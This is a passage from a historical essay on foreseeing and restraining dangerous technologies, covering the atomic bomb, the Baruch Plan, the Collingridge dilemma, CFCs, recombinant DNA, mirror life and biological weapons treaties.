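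Garfinkel and the reformers' defenders are answering different questions. He asks whether anyone could have foreseeably changed the world of 2000, and he is probably right that nobody could. Percival and Chadwick wanted fewer people to die in the next few years. They could pursue that without knowing where industry was heading, because they could count the sick. Garfinkel (2023) also writes in *The impact of artificial intelligence* that such technologies usually transform societies gradually. A gradual transition is hard to see for the people living through it, but they have time to notice particular harms and address them.

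Reformers mostly lacked power. Manchester, the centre of the cotton industry, had no member of Parliament until the Reform Act of 1832, and the first factory law with paid inspectors came a year later. Many working men in towns gained the vote in 1867, eight years before the Public Health Act of 1875. People in towns had already known for decades that their drinking water was foul. Szreter has argued that the new voters helped to break the resistance of small ratepayers to spending on water and sewers. The timing alone doesn't prove this, since towns were also getting richer and cheap loans made building easier.

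## The atomic bomb: predicted years ahead and built anyway

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled from Berlin to London, thought of a way to make an atomic bomb in 1933, twelve years before the first one exploded. Unlike Percival and Chadwick, who could count people who were already sick, he had no existing harm to measure. No small group could have agreed to stop industrialisation, but a few dozen people made the main decisions about the bomb, and many of their letters survive. The bomb is therefore a much better case for testing the four conditions for avoidance: timely evidence, belief, restraint, and restraint that works.

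### A patent on a reaction nobody had seen

In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the time, dismissed talk of power from atoms as "moonshine". Szilard read this in a newspaper and began looking for an exception. If an atom of some element gave off two neutrons (uncharged particles from its nucleus) whenever one neutron hit it, each of those could hit another atom, and the number of reactions would double at every step. About 80 doublings of this *chain reaction* would use up nearly every atom in a kilogram of uranium, and in a bomb they take less than a millionth of a second. Szilard had read H. G. Wells's novel *The World Set Free*, so he thought of weapons as well as power stations.

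Szilard applied for a patent in 1934. That summer he filed amendments covering the critical mass (the smallest amount of material that keeps a chain reaction going) and the reaction's possible use in explosives, according to AI Impacts' *Examples of early action on risks* (2016). The War Office refused to keep the patent secret, but the Admiralty agreed to in 1936, after Szilard warned of bombs thousands of times more powerful than ordinary ones.

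Katja Grace examined these efforts in a 2015 case study for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group concerned with the risks of AI. According to *New report*, MIRI's summary of her conclusions, it is unclear whether Szilard wanted to hide the idea or to interest the armed forces in it, and the patent achieved neither. In Grace's *Interview with Alex Wellerstein*, Wellerstein, a historian, favours the second explanation and thinks Szilard hoped British officials would look closely at the idea and pay for research.

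Wellerstein also defends the physicists who ignored Szilard. The patent relied on a reaction that nobody had observed, and some of the reactions it proposed would have released no energy. He calls Szilard "half-crank and half-visionary", and thinks the patent looks prophetic only if you leave out its mistakes. Szilard foresaw the bomb, but in 1934 there was not yet enough evidence for others to predict it.

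That changed at the end of 1938, when Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann in Berlin discovered fission, the splitting of uranium atoms by neutrons. The news spread in January 1939. *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022) recounts that Enrico Fermi, Frédéric Joliot-Curie and Robert Oppenheimer each thought of a chain reaction within about a week of one another. A careful physicist could therefore see the danger six and a half years before Hiroshima.

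### The campaign for secrecy

Szilard, now in New York, tried to stop physicists from publishing results that would help Germany build a bomb. Fermi, at Columbia University, answered "Nuts!" Both men thought they were being cautious, Fermi by playing down an unlikely possibility and Szilard by assuming that the danger was real and preparing for it.

Weart's *Scientists with a secret* reconstructs the campaign for secrecy from the physicists' papers. In early February 1939, Szilard wrote to Joliot-Curie in Paris that he might later send a cable about withholding results. Two days later, Fermi also wrote to Joliot-Curie but did not mention secrecy. No cable came, so in March the French team published its finding that fission releases neutrons.

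Szilard and Fermi had just found the same thing. On 15 March German troops marched into what remained of Czechoslovakia, and a few days later the two men met Edward Teller to decide whether to publish. Fermi wanted to, but he accepted being outvoted and asked the journal to hold the papers. At the end of March Szilard's group cabled Paris to propose that laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark send their papers to journals to establish who had been first, delay the printing, and share the results privately.

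The plan came close to working. Leading British physicists supported it, as did the editor of the main American physics journal and a rival laboratory in Washington. Niels Bohr went along with it despite his doubts. But the French refused. They imagined a bomb made from tons of ordinary uranium, which seemed many years away. Joliot-Curie believed in open science, and his team needed credit for its discoveries to raise money for reactor research. A mistaken American press release also made them think the main result was already public. As far as they knew, only two refugees on the fringes of Columbia were behind the proposal. Weart suggests that they might have taken it more seriously if it had come from Fermi or Bohr.

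On 22 April French physicists published an estimate of between three and four neutrons per fission (the true figure is about 2.5). Physicists in Britain and Germany then alerted their governments, and German officials held a secret meeting on fission a week later.

A single member can break a pact like this, just as any one of the twenty countries in the example could cool the planet alone. Even if Joliot-Curie had agreed, someone else might well have published later.

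His decision largely ended the effort in 1939, as Grace concluded, but the effort revived the next year. In May 1940 Szilard persuaded Louis Turner of Princeton to hold back a paper that described how to make plutonium, later the explosive in the Nagasaki bomb. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him to withhold a measurement of graphite, which slows neutrons in a reactor, but a senior colleague sided with Szilard. In June two physicists at Berkeley published the first step towards making plutonium, and others protested. Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, then arranged for journals to send him papers on fission before printing them. Within weeks American physicists were censoring themselves completely, with no order from the government.

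How much this secrecy achieved is unclear. German physicists measured graphite badly, rejected it, and came to depend on heavy water from a plant in Norway that the Allies repeatedly sabotaged. Weart thinks Fermi's figure might have corrected their mistake. But Soviet physicists published an accurate figure in an American journal in 1940, as Ord points out, and the Germans don't seem to have noticed. The secrecy also alerted Soviet scientists, who guessed what the Americans were doing when famous names disappeared from the journals.

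Szilard campaigned to keep the bomb from Hitler, not to prevent anyone from building it, and he was asking the American government to support the research.

### The letter to Roosevelt and the Frisch–Peierls memorandum

In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter, written with Szilard, that warned President Roosevelt about a possible German bomb. Roosevelt responded by setting up the Advisory Committee on Uranium. Grace found that the committee does not appear to have caused the later acceleration of the Manhattan Project, the American effort to build the bomb, although popular accounts such as Physics World's *Leo Szilard* treat the letter as the project's origin. The spending supports her finding. By Ord's figures, it rose from about $15 million in the three years before September 1942 to about $1.8 billion in the three years after.

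Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two physicists who had left Germany, had more effect with a memorandum they wrote in Birmingham in early 1940. In 1939 a colleague of Joliot-Curie had estimated the critical mass at 44 tons, or 13 tons inside a shell that reflected neutrons back. Frisch and Peierls considered using only uranium-235, the form that splits most easily and makes up 0.7 percent of natural uranium, and estimated "a pound or two", less than a ten-thousandth of the earlier figures. Their estimate was too low, since the Hiroshima bomb contained 64 kg of enriched uranium, but it meant that an aircraft could carry a bomb.

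Frisch and Peierls's warning to the British government made the danger of an atomic bomb believable, but they also used it to argue for building one. They said that no shelter would protect people from the bomb. If Germany might have one, they reasoned, the best defence was the threat to retaliate, so Britain should start work at once.

Britain's MAUD committee confirmed in July 1941 that a bomb was practical. It underestimated the explosion by a factor of four and the cost of the uranium plant by a factor of more than forty. Lyman Briggs, the chairman of the American committee, filed the British findings without showing them to his scientists. Mark Oliphant, an Australian physicist on the British side, flew to the United States to find out why nobody had replied, and convinced the physicist Ernest Lawrence. Soon Vannevar Bush, who ran American war research, took control of the work and pushed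 for a full programme.

Wellerstein therefore doubts that the bomb would have come later if Einstein had never signed the letter, though he admits this is speculation. Ord gives Szilard more credit for involving the government, but he too says Oliphant's visit prompted action. Low cost estimates may also have helped. Bush expected to spend $400 million when he asked for a production programme in late 1942. The president might have hesitated if he had known the true figure would be about $2 billion.

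### A race with a rival who had dropped out

Frisch later explained that he spoke up because the idea was fairly obvious and some German had very probably had it too. Germany had also started earlier, although its persecution of Jews had driven out many of its best physicists.

| Date | Germany | America and Britain |
|---|---|---|
| April 1939 | Secret meeting, then an army project | The first attempt at secrecy fails |
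| Early 1940 | Reactor research | Frisch–Peierls memorandum |
| April 1942 | A test reactor produces more neutrons than it absorbs | The Americans get this result three months later |
| June 1942 | The armaments minister settles for modest research | No bomb factories yet |
| September 1942 | Small research programme | General Leslie Groves takes charge of a full-scale project |
| November 1944 | Still no working reactor | Captured papers show that there is no German bomb |
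| May 1945 | Surrender | Work continues |

The Americans spent about 99 percent of their bomb project's money after Germany had given up on building a bomb in time for the war. They didn't know Germany had given up, because the Allies did surprisingly little spying on the programme they feared most. In 1943 some of their best scientists worried that Germany might poison food supplies with radioactive material. They began designing such a weapon themselves, then concluded that the threat was unlikely.

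The evidence came late in the war, from the Alsos mission, which followed the advancing armies. Its scientific leader, Samuel Goudsmit, later wrote that the captured German physicists reacted to the news of Hiroshima with "utter incredulity". He thought they had failed because they misunderstood the physics. According to Physics Today's *The elusive truth of Farm Hall*, he accused them of inventing a more flattering explanation, that they had only ever wanted a reactor for peaceful use.

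Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, left when he learned in late 1944 that there was no German project to beat. Hardly anyone followed him, and the project continued for other reasons. The war with Japan was still going on, and American commanders expected a great many deaths in an invasion. Some officials also wanted an advantage over the Soviet Union. Szilard recalled that James Byrnes, soon to be secretary of state, told him Congress would want to know what it had got for two billion dollars.

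Ord thinks the race was a reasonable response to the danger of Hitler having the only bomb. That seems right for 1940 and 1941, when the Germans had a real programme and nobody knew how far it would get. The failure to make a serious effort to check is much harder to defend. Better intelligence could have slowed the race or intensified it. If the Americans had learned in 1942 that Germany had stopped, some of their scientists might have stopped too, but if the Germans had learned how much the Americans were doing, they would probably have started again. In the race model of Armstrong and his colleagues, knowing a rival's capability tends to increase the danger, but in the poison scare of 1943 ignorance increased it.

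Einstein said after the war that he would have done nothing if he had known the Germans would fail to build a bomb. If Wellerstein is right about the letter, Einstein's doing nothing would have changed very little.

### From Bohr to the Franck Report

Bohr had escaped from occupied Denmark and joined the project. By 1944 he was arguing that the Soviet Union would build a bomb too, and that the only way to avoid an arms race was to tell Stalin about the project before using the weapon and to start discussing international control. He made this case to Winston Churchill in May and to Roosevelt in August.

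Churchill rejected Bohr's proposal outright. Ord says Bohr convinced Roosevelt, but *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) says Bohr only thought he had, and that Roosevelt came away suspecting Bohr might be a security risk. The documents support Zaidi and Dafoe's account. In September 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill signed a note in which they ruled out telling the world about the bomb and called for inquiries to make sure Bohr leaked nothing to the Russians.

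Bohr's plan would have revealed little that spies had not already passed to Moscow. John Cairncross, a Soviet spy in London, had sent a summary of the British findings in September 1941, and Klaus Fuchs and others later sent designs from inside the American project. Roosevelt and Churchill didn't know that, so their refusal looks worse in hindsight than it was.

In June 1945 seven scientists in Chicago, led by James Franck and including Szilard, made a similar case in the Franck Report. They argued that America could not keep its monopoly for more than a few years, and that a surprise attack on Japan would destroy the trust any later agreement would need. They proposed demonstrating the bomb to observers from other countries, in a desert or on a barren island. A panel of four senior physicists, including Fermi and Oppenheimer, reluctantly concluded that no demonstration would end the war.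 In July, Szilard and 69 others signed a petition, which never reached President Truman, asking him not to use the bomb before Japan had heard the full terms of surrender and refused them.

The bomb dropped on Hiroshima on 6 August killed about 140,000 people by the end of the year. The bomb dropped on Nagasaki three days later killed about 60 percent as many.

The scientists were right about the timing of an arms race. Bush and his colleague James Conant advised in September 1944 that other countries could catch up within four years, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949. Groves, who had directed the American bomb project, wrote as late as 1948 that Soviet industry was nowhere near able to copy it.

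### The Baruch Plan

International control quickly became official American policy. In March 1946 a group of consultants that included Oppenheimer wrote the Acheson–Lilienthal report for the State Department. They thought inspectors could never police national programmes, because the same plants could serve peaceful or military purposes. So they proposed that a United Nations authority own every uranium mine and every plant that could contribute to a weapon. Any national uranium mine would then be a violation in itself, and inspectors would not have to guess a country's intentions.

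The authority would also spread its plants among the major countries, so that if one government seized the plants on its soil, the others would have their own and would not be far behind. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, the plan relied more on openness and early warning than on punishment. It needed American and Soviet cooperation to work.

Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the proposal, mainly because Congress trusted him. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for the report and changed it. On 14 June 1946 he told the United Nations that it faced "a choice between the quick and the dead" (quoted in Williams 2005). Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, made a counterproposal.

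| | Acheson–Lilienthal report | Baruch Plan | Gromyko's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main measure | UN authority owns all mines and dangerous plants | Authority owns dangerous plants, and licenses or inspects the rest | Ban on making and using atomic weapons |
| America gives up its bombs | In stages, once the authority exists | In stages, after a survey of Soviet resources | Within three months |
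| Violations | Early warning to other states | "Immediate, swift, and sure punishment", with no veto | Each country's own laws, with the veto kept |

The two sides argued most about the veto, although it hardly mattered. If a great power had broken the treaty, the others could have responded even without a Security Council vote.

The order of the steps mattered far more. Baruch wanted the Soviet Union to reveal its uranium supplies while America kept its bombs, so America could have taken the information and then abandoned the plan. Henry Wallace, Truman's secretary of commerce, complained that the Russians had only two cards, American ignorance of their science and of their uranium, and that Baruch was asking to see both before deciding whether to play. Gromyko's order was just as one-sided, because America would have disarmed before anyone could check for a secret Soviet programme.

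Inspection created a further problem. The Americans would be reassured only if inspectors could go anywhere in the Soviet Union to rule out a hidden plant, but that access would also let the inspectors locate targets for bombers.

In December 1946 ten members of the UN's atomic commission voted for the Baruch Plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The Soviet Union had a veto in the Security Council, so its abstention amounted to rejection. According to *You need to know about the Baruch Plan* (2026), the haggling went on until the Soviet test of 1949, and the commission ended in 1952.

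### Was a real chance lost?

Zaidi and Dafoe call the talks' failure "overdetermined", meaning that they would have failed even without some of the causes. Stalin had sped up his programme after Hiroshima and would not admit foreign inspectors. By mid-1946 both governments were negotiating largely for propaganda. Many American officials thought they needed the bomb to defend Europe and expected to keep their lead for many years. America tested two bombs in the Pacific that July, during the talks.

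Others take the attempt at international control more seriously. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's study *The Baruch Plan* describes it as an early and serious effort, and Williams calls the plan revolutionary. Wellerstein says even military men commonly supported international control just after the war. On this reading, America could have approached Stalin in 1944, as Bohr wanted, or offered him the Acheson–Lilienthal report without Baruch's changes.

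The pessimists have the better case for 1946. Stalin would not have accepted inspectors even under a fairer order of steps, and neither the American nor the Soviet government trusted the other enough to go first. An approach in 1944, when the two countries were still allies and nobody had used the bomb, might have gone better. But Stalin already had a bomb programme by then, and a warning from Roosevelt would not have removed his reasons for wanting the weapon.

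Building the bomb later may have been the better chance. Stalin died in March 1953, less than eight years after the first American test. In peacetime, Congress might not have paid for such a huge industrial project, and without American plans to steal, the Soviet Union would have needed longer too. But a slower race might have ended with two governments building bombs in secret, the outcome Bush feared most.

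Even a signed agreement might not have worked. The Acheson–Lilienthal report relied on "denaturing" uranium so that power stations could use it but bomb-makers could not, which turned out to be technically impossible. Low-grade uranium ore is also too common for anyone to control all of it. The first two conditions were met by 1941, the third failed, and nobody tested the fourth.

### What later treaties achieved

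America and the Soviet Union had more than 100 bombs between them in 1949 and more than 10,000 ten years later. Governments dealt with parts of the problem separately. They created the International Atomic Energy Agency in 1957 to inspect civilian nuclear plants. In 1963 America, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing in the atmosphere, which reduced radioactive fallout. Under a 1968 treaty, most countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them.

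The first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) capped the number of missile launchers in 1972. Satellites could count launchers by then, so neither side had to admit inspectors, and the difficulty that had defeated Baruch mattered much less. The SALT agreements did not shrink the arsenals, but ControlAI's *Cold War to Code War* credits them with preparing the way for treaties that did. The world total fell from about 70,000 warheads in 1986 to about 12,000.

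No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. It is hard to tell how much the treaties contributed to that, because fear of retaliation and luck would have had the same effect, and most of the cuts to nuclear arsenals came as the Cold War was ending or after it. Those cuts can also be reversed. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals, expired in February 2026. Glaser (2025), in *How Scientists and Engineers Can Help Shape Technologies*, notes that the number of weapons is rising again for the first time since the Cold War.

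### What Grace and Ord conclude

Grace credits Szilard with several correct predictions, including that a chain reaction was possible and that atomic bombs could matter in a war with Germany. She thinks his secrecy campaign probably slowed the German programme on average, but may have made little difference because the Germans were far behind for other reasons. MIRI warns that nobody had independently vetted these conclusions.

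Ord is struck by how much individuals mattered, and thinks some of them changed the date of the bomb by a year or more. Briggs held up the American programme by filing away a report, until Oliphant flew to the United States and got it moving again. Ord credits the scientists with great foresight and some successes, but does not think their efforts to steer events clearly did good overall.

Ord also describes how, in 1942, Teller noticed that the heat of an atomic explosion might set off a reaction in the air or the oceans that would burn up the world. The physicists did new calculations and correctly decided that this could not happen, but because of wartime secrecy no outsider checked their work. In 1954 scientists at Los Alamos calculated that a hydrogen bomb would release the energy of 5 million tons of TNT, but it released three times as much because they had wrongly assumed that one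 form of lithium would not react. Ord thinks a risk to all of humanity called for less than a 1 percent chance of a major error in the calculations, and he doubts that the physicists of 1942 achieved that. He suggests that a second team should have worked on the problem independently.

Ord treats the bomb as something of a natural experiment, because five powers tried to build one. But all five were fighting the same war, so we can learn little from the comparison about how a technology develops in peacetime or in private companies. His study also stops in 1945, before the Baruch Plan. And he admits that his list of influential people is biased towards those whose actions mattered. It leaves out anyone who saw the danger, tried just as hard and changed nothing, so we can't tell from it how much influence a worried scientist should expect to have.

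## Technologies restrained before the worst harm

The atomic bomb would have been easiest to stop in 1934, when hardly anyone was working on it, but nobody then had good evidence that it was possible. By the time the evidence was good, governments at war were paying to develop it. The British scholar David Collingridge described this problem, now called the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). He wrote that while people can still control a technology, "not enough can be known about its harmful social consequences" to justify doing so, and that by the time the consequences are apparent, "control has become costly and slow". Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, complain that most people who cite this passage ignore the rest of his work, which is largely about how to deal with the dilemma.

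### Keeping mistakes cheap

Croy (1996) recounts Collingridge's example of the car in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*. In 1908 it would have been easy to change how people designed and used cars, but nobody could have predicted the air pollution. Seventy years later everyone knew about the pollution, but so many other things depended on cars that changing cars meant changing those things too. Collingridge called this "entrenchment", and the lock-in that kept farmers farming is an extreme form of it.

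Entrenchment can look like good planning. Suppose officials expect demand for electricity to grow and build extra power stations to be safe. Plentiful electricity encourages people to use more of it, so the forecast comes true and the officials build again. Collingridge called this the "hedging circle".

He thought it was hopeless to try to predict the effects of new technologies better. He proposed instead choosing technologies whose mistakes people can discover quickly and undo cheaply, which favours small units over large ones and several options over one. He distrusted projects such as nuclear power stations and the space shuttle, which take many years, need a lot of capital and rely on specialised infrastructure.

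Flexibility usually costs more. Suppose a country can build one large power station for $1 billion, or ten small ones, one after another, for $120 million each. The small ones cost $200 million more in total. But if the design proves dangerous after the country has built two of them, it loses $240 million instead of $1 billion. If *q* is the probability that the design is dangerous, the average bill for the small stations, in millions of dollars, is:

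1,200 × (1 − *q*) + 240 × *q* = 1,200 − 960*q*

This is less than $1 billion if *q* is above about 21 percent. Using the result requires an estimate of *q*, which Collingridge had said nobody can make early on. Croy considers this the basic weakness of his case. Liebert and Schmidt add in *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience* (2010) that if people took Collingridge's criteria seriously, they might stop developing new technologies at all.

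Croy proposes a weaker rule, that some of the options under development should always be easy to correct. He also seems right that ignorance comes in degrees, since the effects of electric cars were much easier to forecast in 1990 than those of petrol cars were in 1908. A rough guess at *q* may be enough if a mistake would cost far more than the power station.

The dilemma is also less general than it sounds. A new machine often does harm in familiar ways, such as by burning fuel, and engineers can predict that harm before the machine is built. In *Social Control of Technological Risks*, Parson finds that governments have managed such risks fairly well but have struggled when scientists had not yet discovered how a technology caused harm, as with the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer.

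### The ozone layer

Thomas Midgley, the chemist who developed leaded petrol, also helped to invent chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in 1928. They were safer than the gases used in earlier refrigerators, which could poison people or catch fire. Manufacturers later used CFCs in spray cans and foam.

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) drift up to the stratosphere, because hardly anything in the lower air breaks them down. There, ultraviolet light splits them and frees chlorine. Each chlorine atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules because the reactions don't use it up. Ozone blocks ultraviolet light, so losing it would mean more skin cancer.

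Nobody had yet measured the predicted ozone loss, but many Americans stopped buying spray cans, and in 1978 the United States banned most of those that used CFCs. Progress then slowed, partly because new calculations suggested that the loss would be smaller. In March 1985 governments signed the Vienna Convention, which committed them to research and cooperation but did not require them to cut CFCs.

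Two months later, Joseph Farman and two colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported that October ozone levels above their base had fallen by about a third since the 1960s. NASA's satellite had measured the same loss, but its software had flagged the readings as probable errors. Molina and Rowland had predicted a slow global loss of ozone, not a hole over Antarctica, which depends on chemistry that nobody had thought of.

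Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987, before scientists had firmly established that CFCs caused the Antarctic ozone hole. It required rich countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by about 1999. It also required regular reviews of the science so that governments could tighten the limits, and within five years they had agreed to phase out these CFCs completely in rich countries by 1996. The treaty was therefore easy to revise, which is close to what Collingridge recommended for technologies.

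Substitutes made the phase-out affordable. Spray cans could use other gases or a simple pump, often at lower cost. Replacing CFCs in refrigerators was harder, but DuPont, the largest producer, expected that it could sell replacements if everyone had to switch. In 1986 it endorsed international limits. Some of the replacements were powerful greenhouse gases, and in 2016 governments amended the treaty to cut those too.

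It also helped that a small number of companies made nearly all the CFCs, with DuPont making about a quarter. Regulators could deal with these companies instead of the hundreds of millions of people who owned refrigerators. Treaty members stopped trading in CFCs with countries that had not joined, so a country that stayed out lost customers and suppliers. Poorer countries got ten extra years to make the change and, from the early 1990s, money from a fund to pay for it. China and India joined after the richer countries had agreed to the fund.

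Cheating was possible but hard to hide, because CFCs mix through the whole atmosphere. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one CFC had been rising since about 2012, although countries reported almost no production. Another team traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions then fell quickly.

According to Geographical, countries have now phased out more than 99 percent of the substances that deplete ozone. The ozone layer recovers much more slowly, because the old gases stay in the air for decades. In 2024 the greatest shortfall of ozone over Antarctica was 46.1 million tonnes, below the average for 1990 to 2020, as Down To Earth's *World Ozone Day* reports. WMO (2025), the UN's weather agency, attributes the low loss that year partly to natural causes. The hole was small again in 2025. If current policies continue, WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms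 long-term recovery trend* projects that ozone will return to its 1980 level by about 2040 outside the polar regions, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic, which is 92 years after the 1974 warning.

All four conditions for avoidance were met, but the outcome also depended on chance. The chemist Paul Crutzen, who shared a Nobel Prize with Molina and Rowland, pointed out that industry could have based these products on bromine instead of chlorine. Bromine destroys ozone far more efficiently, and he thought the ozone hole would have covered the whole world by the 1970s, before anyone understood the cause. Parson argues more generally that late controls can count as a success only if the damage develops slowly enough to allow for the delay.

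### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms, a technique called recombinant DNA. Paul Berg of Stanford combined DNA from a monkey virus that can cause cancer with other DNA, and planned to put the result into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Another scientist, Bob Pollack, objected, and Berg gave up the experiment.

In 1973 Herbert Boyer presented a method that made it much easier to combine DNA from different organisms, so many laboratories could soon be doing it. Paul Berg and other leading biologists published a letter on 26 July 1974 asking everyone to stop two kinds of experiment (Grace 2015, *The Asilomar Conference*). *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* describes these as giving bacteria resistance genes they did not already have, and joining DNA from animal viruses to the rings of DNA that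 bacteria copy. As far as Grace could find, everybody complied.

The pause lasted about seven months. In February 1975 scientists from around the world met at Asilomar in California, together with lawyers, officials and journalists. The scientists agreed to resume most of the work, with stricter rules for experiments that seemed more dangerous. Riskier experiments needed better-sealed laboratories and bacteria bred to die outside the laboratory, and the scientists ruled out a small class of experiments altogether. James Watson, who had signed the letter asking for the pause, was among those who voted against the final document.

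Biologists followed the rules because they had a lot to lose by breaking them. The National Institutes of Health, which funded much of the research in the United States, made compliance a condition of funding. Companies complied voluntarily. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* describes how a committee set up by the molecular biologists' own organisation helped to frame guidelines in Europe. No funding body backed Szilard when he asked for secrecy about fission in 1939.

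The danger of combining DNA from different species now looks close to non-existent, so the warning was probably a false alarm, though many of those who gave it never thought disaster was likely. Biologists still disagree about whether those who gave the warning should have known better. Bernard Davis argued at the time that the new organisms would compete poorly with natural ones, and scientists already knew that mutants were usually weak. But they did not know that DNA often moves between species in nature, which is one of the best reasons to think such combinations are not especially dangerous.

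If the danger had been real, the rules might not have been enough. Grace imagines organisms escaping about once a month, and precautions that halve the rate. This would halve the number of outbreaks if the organism caused stomach aches, but if a single escape could destroy civilisation, it would delay the destruction by only about a month. The weakened bacteria also turned out to be hardier than people had believed.

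It is also unclear whether the scientists would have accepted a permanent halt. They wanted to get back to work, and many hoped regulating themselves would keep the government from regulating them. They left weapons and human genetic engineering off the agenda. David Baltimore, one of the organisers, told Grace they spent little time on dangers more than five years away.

As evidence came in, officials relaxed the rules, and by 2015 few remained. The strongest point in favour of Asilomar is that the biologists erred on the side of caution, since they could lift a pause but perhaps not undo the release of a new disease.

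Later attempts to repeat Asilomar have had mixed results. *Trust in Science* compares Asilomar with the calls since 2015 for scientists not to alter human embryos in ways that children would inherit. Nearly all scientists held back, but in 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls from embryos he had altered in this way. A Chinese court sent him to prison.

### Mirror life

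Many of the molecules in living things can take a left-handed or a right-handed form, but life uses only one. Mirror life, which nobody has made, would be built from the opposite forms. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned that mirror bacteria could cause lethal and uncontrollable infections in people, animals and plants. The Express Tribune's *'Mirror bacteria' synthesis could pose threat to humanity, experts warn* (2024) reports that the scientists called for a worldwide halt to research aimed at creating these bacteria.

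Some of those scientists were giving up their own work, including Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, who had been trying to build a mirror cell. "We have time for the conversation," she said, as quoted by ZME Science. The scientists thought a mirror organism was probably at least ten years away, which would make this a rare case of acting early. When AI Impacts looked for people who had acted on a new kind of danger 15 or more years ahead, it listed four examples. Three were Szilard's efforts on the atomic bomb, and the fourth was H. G. Wells's *The World Set Free*.

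Scientists have so far agreed only on a norm for mirror life, not a law. They met at Asilomar and at the Institut Pasteur in Paris in 2025, and hundreds of scientists, ethicists, security experts and officials came to support some form of safeguards, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). The research institute, which held its own meeting, wrote that governments had yet to make the necessary commitments. In March 2026 the UN's scientific advisory board warned that the ability to create mirror life was growing and that progress could increase "the range of actors who might attempt" it, as quoted by BBC Science Focus.

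Few people defend making a mirror organism, and the dispute is mainly about how early to stop research that could lead to one. Mirror-image molecules cannot reproduce by themselves, and some may make good medicines because the body breaks them down slowly. Ting Zhu, a Chinese biologist who studies these molecules, has argued against stopping that work. A ban on whole organisms would barely restrict such scientists, but it would leave others free to develop most of what a mirror organism requires. An earlier limit would be safer but would mean giving up treatments.

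It is too early to count mirror life as a success. Restraint has required little sacrifice so far, since nobody can yet build a mirror organism and nobody has a product to sell. Restraint may be harder to maintain if the work gets easier, because a norm among the few laboratories that can do this research today may have little influence on the many that could do it later.

### The Biological Weapons Convention

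The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 already forbids the use of mirror bacteria, or any other organism, as a weapon. States promised never to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons, and to destroy any they had. The United States had given up its own in 1969. It lost little security by doing so, because it still had thousands of nuclear warheads.

The convention had no inspectors. A country that suspected a violation could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The Soviet Union was one of the convention's three official sponsors, but within about two years of signing, it set up Biopreparat, which secretly worked on weapons while claiming to do civilian research. The programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people.

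In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. American intelligence suspected the truth, but some respected Western scientists found the official story plausible, and nobody could go and check. In 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Soviet biological weapons institute, defected to Britain and described the weapons programme. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that it had existed, and two years later a team of American and Russian researchers showed that the victims had been downwind of the plant.

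A vaccine factory and a biological weapons factory can use much the same equipment, so a visitor may not be able to tell them apart, whereas a missile launcher is much easier to recognise, even from space. Ken Alibek, a senior Soviet official who defected, said that he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were cheating too. If so, the two countries were in something like an assurance game, and the Soviet side misjudged its rival.

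Governments later spent years negotiating a system of inspections for the Biological Weapons Convention, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that it would expose company secrets without catching cheats. The convention still has no inspectors. It may have discouraged many other countries from developing biological weapons, and most of them seem to have kept their promise, but the Soviet Union ran a large secret programme for almost 20 years without proof reaching the outside world.

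### Comparing the cases

| | CFCs | Recombinant DNA | Mirror life | Biological weapons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years of notice | 11, from theory to measured hole | About 1, from the new method to the pause | At least 10, by the scientists' estimate | None, as states already had them |
| Number of actors | A few large producers | Perhaps a few hundred laboratories | A few laboratories, more later | Dozens of states |
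| Cost of restraint | Moderate, and less than industry feared | A seven-month pause, then extra precautions | Low so far | Low for a nuclear power |
| Checking compliance | Fairly easy, from the air | Fairly easy, through funding | Hard if the methods spread | Very hard |
| Outcome | Over 99 percent phased out | Pause held, danger apparently tiny | Undecided | Large secret violation |

How easily compliance could be checked fits the results better than how much notice people had. Biologists had about a year's notice and managed a complete pause, while governments that had known about biological weapons for decades signed a treaty that one of its sponsors broke almost at once. But these four cases cannot show whether ease of checking was the cause, because the restraint that was easiest to check also involved the fewest or best-organised actors.

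None of these technologies was both hugely valuable to its owner and hard to replace. Fission was both, at least in wartime, and the attempt to restrain it failed. The table is therefore some evidence that people can give up a dangerous technology when the sacrifice is moderate, but almost none that they can do so when they expect the technology to decide a war.

### Technologies that leave no trace

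People remember the ozone treaty because the danger became famous. A company that quietly drops a risky product leaves little for historians to find, so restraint may be more common than it looks. But the company may have dropped the product because it was unprofitable, which would not be restraint.

AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* tries to address the question of profit by looking only for cases in which somebody could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back because it would harm others. It finds candidates by brainstorming, asking people and searching existing writing, so it still depends on what people remember. The group has studied three cases in detail. The values below come from AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued*, which lists CFCs and various weapons as plausible cases that the group has not investigated.

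| Technology | Estimated value given up | What held it back |
|---|---|---|
| Cooling the planet by geoengineering | $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century | Scientists and environmental groups opposed experiments |
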